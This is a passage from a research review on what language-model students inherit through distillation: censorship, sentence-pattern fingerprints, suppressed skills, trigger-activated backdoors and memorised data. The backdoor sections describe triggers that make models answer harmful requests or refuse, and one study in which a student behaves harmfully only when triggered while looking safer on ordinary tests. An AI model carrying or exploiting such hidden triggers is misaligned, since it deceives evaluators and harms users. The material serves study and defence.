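### Why the results on censorship disagree

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors but three models from OpenAI and Meta answer. They gave these prompts to the six distilled models, which censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them.

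| | Replication | Yu and colleagues | Naseh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 20,000 answers on varied subjects | Fewer than 200 corrections to financial reasoning | About 800,000 examples from R1 |
| Student before training | Pretrained Llama with 3 billion parameters | GPT-OSS-120B, already trained as an assistant | Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters |
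| What counts as censorship | Denying documented facts | A higher censorship score than on a matched question | Refusing, or giving a stock pro-China answer |
| Student's result | About 35%, from 1% | No detectable change | At most 0.30% |

The training prompts differ most. Varied prompts can show how a teacher handles authority, blame and disputed facts, which don't come up when it corrects an interest calculation. The role-play experiments suggest that a few such prompts can be decisive.

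The students also differed in their earlier training. A purely pretrained model has no settled way of answering as an assistant, so it may adopt its teacher's whole manner. GPT-OSS already had such a manner, and a short course of corrections did little to change it. The training method may also have helped preserve it. Piskorz and colleagues found that a student trained on its own text with reverse KL largely kept its own habits, and CTGT's method is close to that combination.

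The choice of measure also matters, because a student can be evasive without refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 politically sensitive topics to the full R1 model, which returned an error or an empty answer for only 12. But its final answers often left out or softened material from its reasoning. A count of refusals would have missed nearly all of this, so DeepSeek's students may still soften their answers even though their refusal rates are tiny. The same paper cites earlier work as finding far more censorship in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with the count by Naseh and colleagues.

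Measurement can't explain the whole disagreement, because the score that Yu and colleagues used detected softened answers in the teacher but none in the student. I suspect the range of the training prompts matters most, followed by the student's existing habits. Training GPT-OSS on 20,000 of DeepSeek's answers to varied prompts, then scoring it with the matched pairs, would test this.

Censorship transfers when the training data include it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 worked solutions, then repeated the training with some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. With 30 such answers, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and to more questions on other sensitive subjects. With ten, it censored its answers to 82% of the Taiwan questions, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence.

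Both of these students also improved on the original model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model scored 77.0% before training, 84.6% after training on the solutions alone and 81.2% with the 30 censored answers added. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 33.8%, 41.9% and 43.4%, in the same order. Neither test would have shown which student had learned to censor. DeepSeek's own students probably censor so little because few of R1's censored answers got into their training data.

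### Sentence patterns as a signature

Political views appear in only some of a teacher's answers, but the way it builds sentences appears in nearly all of them. In theory, students should keep such regular features, and several studies have used them to identify a student's teacher.

A student's wording is a poor guide to which model taught it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five larger models. They tried to identify the teacher by measuring how closely a student's words resembled each candidate's, and by checking which candidate assigned the student's text the highest probability. Both methods did hardly better than chance. Replacing each word with its part of speech worked better. "The old model fails" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. Using the frequency of such patterns, a simple classifier identified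 the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

The students were far smaller than their teachers, so these results don't cover students that surpass their teachers. But the comparison is between students of different teachers on the same task, so the task itself can't be the source of the patterns.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that identifying a teacher from the student alone is very hard, but becomes feasible with an earlier version of the student for comparison. The earlier version shows what the student already did, which makes what it learned later easier to identify.

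Auditors often have no earlier version. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, get by with the current outputs of the student and the candidate teachers. Their method, SCOUT, works as follows:

1. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in each candidate's answers and averages them into a profile.
2. It discards the patterns that all candidates use about equally often.
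3. It measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.
4. It compares that distance with how far the other candidates are from the same profile.

The last step corrects for candidates that resemble everyone. Suppose the student's distance from candidate A is 0.30, while the other candidates' distances from A average 0.40 with a spread of 0.05. The student is two spreads closer to A than the average. Its distance from candidate B is only 0.28, but the others average 0.29 from B with the same spread, so the student is just 0.2 spreads closer than the average. A is therefore the more likely teacher, even though the student is closer to B.

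Jang and colleagues applied SCOUT to twelve public models descended from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Other groups had trained these models further, in ten cases by reinforcement learning or self-play with no more answers from R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both mathematics and conversation. It didn't identify R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen models that the students were built on, so the pattern came with distillation.

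Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen models through their published training histories. The resemblance to the teacher appeared at distillation and persisted at every later checkpoint, including after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers regardless of sentence structure, so a student could keep improving long after distillation and still write like its teacher. They didn't test whether any of these models had surpassed R1.

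A similar style doesn't prove that one model learned from another. SCOUT can only choose among the candidate teachers it is given, and it does much worse when several of them are closely related. Jang and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify. This suggests that training on new written answers can overwrite a style that reinforcement learning leaves intact.

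### Habits of problem-solving

A student can also learn its teacher's way of doing a task. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced the reasoning of three distilled models, two of them from DeepSeek. On new problems, the models still produced steps that came from the teacher rather than from their own earlier habits, and the presence of these steps correlated with performance. When a student is still learning from a better teacher, the inherited steps may be part of the skill, unlike a preference for an animal or a doubt about the date.

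*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares the actions of ten coding agents on a standard set of software problems, such as searching a repository, reading a file, editing it and running a test. A classifier could tell which agent had produced a given sequence of actions 85.7% of the time. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on the recorded work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

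Oderinwale measured the difference between two agents' habits with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they use every action equally often and 1 if they have no actions in common. These were the results:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student | 0.25 |
| Different generations within one model family | 0.52 |
| The same model in two different agent frameworks | 0.53 |

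By this measure, the Qwen-based student works more like its Claude teacher than successive models from one company work like each other. The two share their most distinctive habit, which is running a test immediately after creating a file. The teacher does this 9.7 times as often as the other agents, and the student 6.0 times as often. The student used every kind of action its teacher did, but relied more heavily on some.

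This comparison covers only one teacher-student pair and has no control. Teacher and student ran in the same agent framework, which may account for some of the resemblance. Testing an untrained Qwen model in that framework would show how much. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but the evidence is thin. The student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, compared with 19.3% for its failed attempts.

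## Traits the teacher rarely shows: backdoors, suppressed skills and memorised data

A student almost inevitably picks up its teacher's sentence patterns, but some properties stored in the teacher's weights almost never show in its outputs. Examples include a skill that a developer has trained the model to hide, a behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase, and a private email memorised from the training data. Because distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs rather than copying its weights, the student might not inherit these properties.

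### Suppressed skills

Unlearning is training meant to remove a skill or knowledge from a trained model. It usually only suppresses what it targets, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation makes the removal last.

Researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained a larger model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division. To measure how much of a skill remained, they fine-tuned each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. For comparison, they trained models without the unwanted material.

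The most informative test used a clean model as the teacher. Two students, one starting from random weights and the other from the model that had the unwanted skill, learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly. They behaved alike after distillation, but the student that started with the skill recovered it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the clean teacher did. Both had the same teacher and data, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

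A developer normally has no clean model, so Lee and colleagues next used suppressed models as teachers. One unlearning method cut accuracy from 87% to about 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to about 80% on addition and subtraction. Students with random starting weights then learned to match these models. The students kept the wanted skills and regained the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases about as slowly as the clean model. The benefit was smaller where unlearning had worked badly.

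These students were trained on Korean text and multiplication problems during distillation, but their teachers, whose skills in both had been suppressed, gave uninformative answers. Data can therefore cover a trait's subject without passing on the trait. The students had less of the suppressed skills than their teachers, but the experiments don't show that they were better at the tasks they were meant to learn.

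Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed model's weights + α × random noise

With a larger α, relearning is slower and the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, this method matched the clean model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

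The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. With α at 0.25, relearning slowed, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, the score fell to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect the model was repaired too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on.

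### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. They trained an untampered Llama 2 model to match each teacher's output probabilities on ordinary instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of requests, while the students did so for less than 6%. The student of the 93% teacher gave harmful answers to 2%.

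Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. The teachers' triggers appeared in no more than about 1% of the instructions, so the teachers' outputs contained almost no information about the backdoors.

The protection came from the rarity of the triggers, and not from distillation itself. De Muri and colleagues found that a backdoor can persist if ordinary data affect it enough to shift the teacher's probabilities, even when the teacher's visible answers stay normal. They tested this with a backdoor that makes a model answer in French:

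| Teacher and student | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to a smaller Qwen2.5 | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The Mistral student comes from a different developer, so this kind of transfer doesn't depend on shared starting weights. It does depend on the data, since transfer rose as the researchers gradually restored the instructions they had removed for affecting the backdoor.

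A student can also show a trait without the trigger that its teacher needs. When the teacher had a backdoor for harmful answers, the Mistral student answered about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, although its teacher answered only 4% without it. Fine-tuning in general may explain part of this, since students of an untampered Llama 3 teacher also answered 10% to 20%.

Song and Zheng describe an on-policy experiment by Luo and colleagues in which the distillation prompts contained the backdoor trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully when it saw the trigger but became better at refusing harmful requests when it didn't, so an ordinary safety test without the trigger would have shown only the improvement.

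### One training method, two hidden traits

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a backdoor with a more diffuse property. Some of their Qwen and Gemma teachers had trained on questions from a benchmark, either GPQA or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The students trained on 3,000 number lists or on 3,000 ordinary questions, learning either from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. These are averages over four students:

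| What the student learned from | Gain on GPQA | Gain on ARC | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, text | +3.2 points | +2.4 points | 1.1% |
| Number lists, probabilities | +1.9 | +1.9 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary questions, text | +4.8 | +3.2 | 1.1% |
| Ordinary questions, probabilities | +4.8 | +2.5 | 57.5% |

The untrained students refused 0.75% of requests with the trigger. The last column is for a trigger of the kind that can persist.

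The researchers also ran a control for one student, Qwen3-0.6B, using a teacher that hadn't trained on the benchmark. On ARC, the student whose teacher had trained on the benchmark scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher than the control, depending on the method. The GPQA result for number lists is much weaker, because the student trained on the text of the lists beat the control by only 1.5 points, or three questions, in a single run. Only the Gemma-4B students on ARC finished above their teacher, and Gemma-4B had scored higher than the teacher before training.

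Training on a benchmark probably shifts the teacher's outputs slightly on almost every input, while a backdoor leaves most of them unchanged. Small shifts are hard to detect in sampled text. If the teacher's probability of refusing rises to 0.1% on each of 300 harmless questions, there is a 74% chance that none of its 300 written answers is a refusal, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is trained on the raised probability for every question.

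Mansurov and colleagues also found some transfer with triggers that are very unlikely to appear in ordinary questions, such as an invented word. After training to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions, the Gemma-4B student refused 41.5% of requests containing that word and 4% of those without it. This is hard to reconcile with the near-total loss of rare-trigger backdoors in Llama 2. The results may differ because chat models can already refuse requests, whereas answering harmful ones goes against their training.

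Students of the teacher's size, which also shared its base model, picked up more of the backdoor than smaller students did in all eight comparisons on ordinary questions with probabilities. Either their size or the shared base model could explain this.

A developer could easily have missed these refusals because the students phrased them in their own words. A search for the teacher's exact refusal sentence found no matches, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

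### Memorised training data

Engineers have often proposed distillation as a way to protect private training data, since the student never sees the data directly. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed that this protection is limited. They used membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in the training data. For the 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures that distillation protected least, switching the attack from the teacher to the student reduced its accuracy by less than 8 percentage points.

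In one case, researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot, using only predictions on ten other pictures. Eight of the ten didn't show birds, but many had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as slightly bird-like. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy distillation can also produce students that reveal which records a developer supplied to the teacher during training.

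Reproducing a training text word for word is a more serious leak than revealing that the text was in the training data, and distillation reduces it more. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large teachers on a million web passages, then trained smaller students to match the teachers' probabilities on the same passages. They also trained control models of the students' size on the passages without a teacher. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50.

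| Model family | Student | Control | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

The students predicted new text better than the controls but not as well as their teachers. In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the control hadn't, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. Nearly everything else the student had memorised was easy, repetitive text that the control had memorised too. Inheritance was more visible in Qwen-3, where 27% of what the student had memorised came from the teacher alone.

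In this experiment, the distillation data included every memorised passage, so the student's limited capacity must explain much of the drop in memorisation. Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to become confident about text it can't predict, while matching a teacher's probabilities lets it remain unsure. A Pythia student trained on the teacher's generated text memorised about as much overall, but inherited 50 of the passages the teacher had memorised instead of 18.

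What a student memorises still depends on the data used for distillation. When the researchers removed the 706 passages that the Pythia student had memorised and distilled again, the new student memorised only four of them, although its teacher had trained on all 706.

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) describes students that outscored their teacher and also memorised less of the training data. The teacher was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions and answers. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a model's answers to new questions share with reference answers.

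| Model | Score on new questions | Training answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.33 | 65.4% |
| Control, 760 million | 0.31 | 52.3% |
| Student, 760 million, forward KL | 0.34 | 47.2% |
| Student, 760 million, reverse KL | 0.36 | 9.0% |

Both students beat the teacher, but by small margins, and word overlap with a reference answer is a crude measure of quality. The student trained with reverse KL reproduced far fewer answers than the control.

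Translation models gave the opposite result. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students from scratch on a teacher's translations of its own training sentences. They counted how often a model reproduced a memorised translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. Students did this less often than their teachers but 57% more often than controls trained on the original translations, even though the students had seen only the 18% of those originals that the teacher reproduced exactly.

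Overall, the students translated less well than their teachers. But on sentences whose original translations were very poor, they translated better than both the teachers and the controls, according to an automatic measure. A student can therefore handle bad data better than its teacher and still inherit some of the text the teacher memorised. Dankers and Raunak reduced the students' memorisation by about a quarter on average by briefly fine-tuning the teacher on good translations before distillation.

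### Recovering answers the student never saw

In principle, a student can recover memorised answers that are missing from the distillation data. Suppose a teacher computes a logit as 2x + 3y. Its logit is 7 for the input (2, 1) and 8 for (1, 2), which is enough to work out both weights. The student can then reproduce the teacher's answer to every other input, including ones the teacher had memorised.

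Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found that students can learn memorised data they never saw from a teacher's soft labels, at least in small networks. One of their teachers memorised random labels from three classes. Students trained on its soft labels for 60% of the examples got about 50% of the remaining examples right, compared with about 30% for students trained only on the bare labels.

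In another experiment, the teachers had memorised sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, without learning the general rule. At temperature 10, students that saw enough of the memorised sums also got all the other memorised sums right, but did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen. At temperature 0.1, the soft labels contained little beyond the correct answers, and students with enough examples learned the rule and outperformed their teachers.

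Jagielski and colleagues also found more leakage at higher temperatures, whereas Borkar and colleagues found less, probably because the studies measured leakage differently. A model has to be confident of every token to reproduce a passage exactly, and softer targets discourage that confidence. But softer targets also contain more of the faint traces that the other two studies detected.

A language model has far too many weights for ordinary distillation data to determine them all, so complete recovery is unlikely. But Behrens and Zdeborová show that a student can still learn a fact the teacher memorised when that fact is left out of the data.

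### Outputs and starting weights

In most of these results, whether the student inherits a trait depends on whether the teacher's outputs on the distillation data reflect it and whether the student starts from the teacher's base model.

| | Student starts from random weights or another model | Student starts from the teacher's base model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reflect the trait | Memorised translations transfer (Dankers and Raunak), and so does a backdoor from Llama 2 to Mistral (De Muri and colleagues) | A backdoor transfers from Llama 2 to Llama 2 (De Muri and colleagues) |
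| Outputs hardly reflect it | Suppressed skills remain hard to relearn (Lee and colleagues) | Suppressed skills return quickly (Lee and colleagues). Rare-trigger backdoors mostly disappear in Llama 2 (De Muri and colleagues) but partly survive in Gemma (Mansurov and colleagues) |

A student that starts from random weights has no skills or habits, and it acquires only what helps it match the teacher's outputs. If the teacher never writes good Korean, training doesn't reward the student for learning Korean. The student can therefore end up without unwanted traits that are in the teacher's weights but don't show in the teacher's outputs.

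Sharing a base model can undo this advantage. If the trait was already in the base model, the student has it before distillation begins, and learning to match the teacher's outputs may only hide it.

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can pick up a trait the teacher acquired later, even from outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. This happens because a small step of imitation can't move the student's weights in a direction opposed to the teacher's own change. A student trained on a teacher's number lists picked up its habit of answering in French after a female name in this way.

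Most developers start from a pretrained model, because training from random weights takes far more data and compute. Choosing a base model from a different company than the teacher's avoids anything hidden in the teacher's base model, but the student keeps any hidden traits of the model it starts from.
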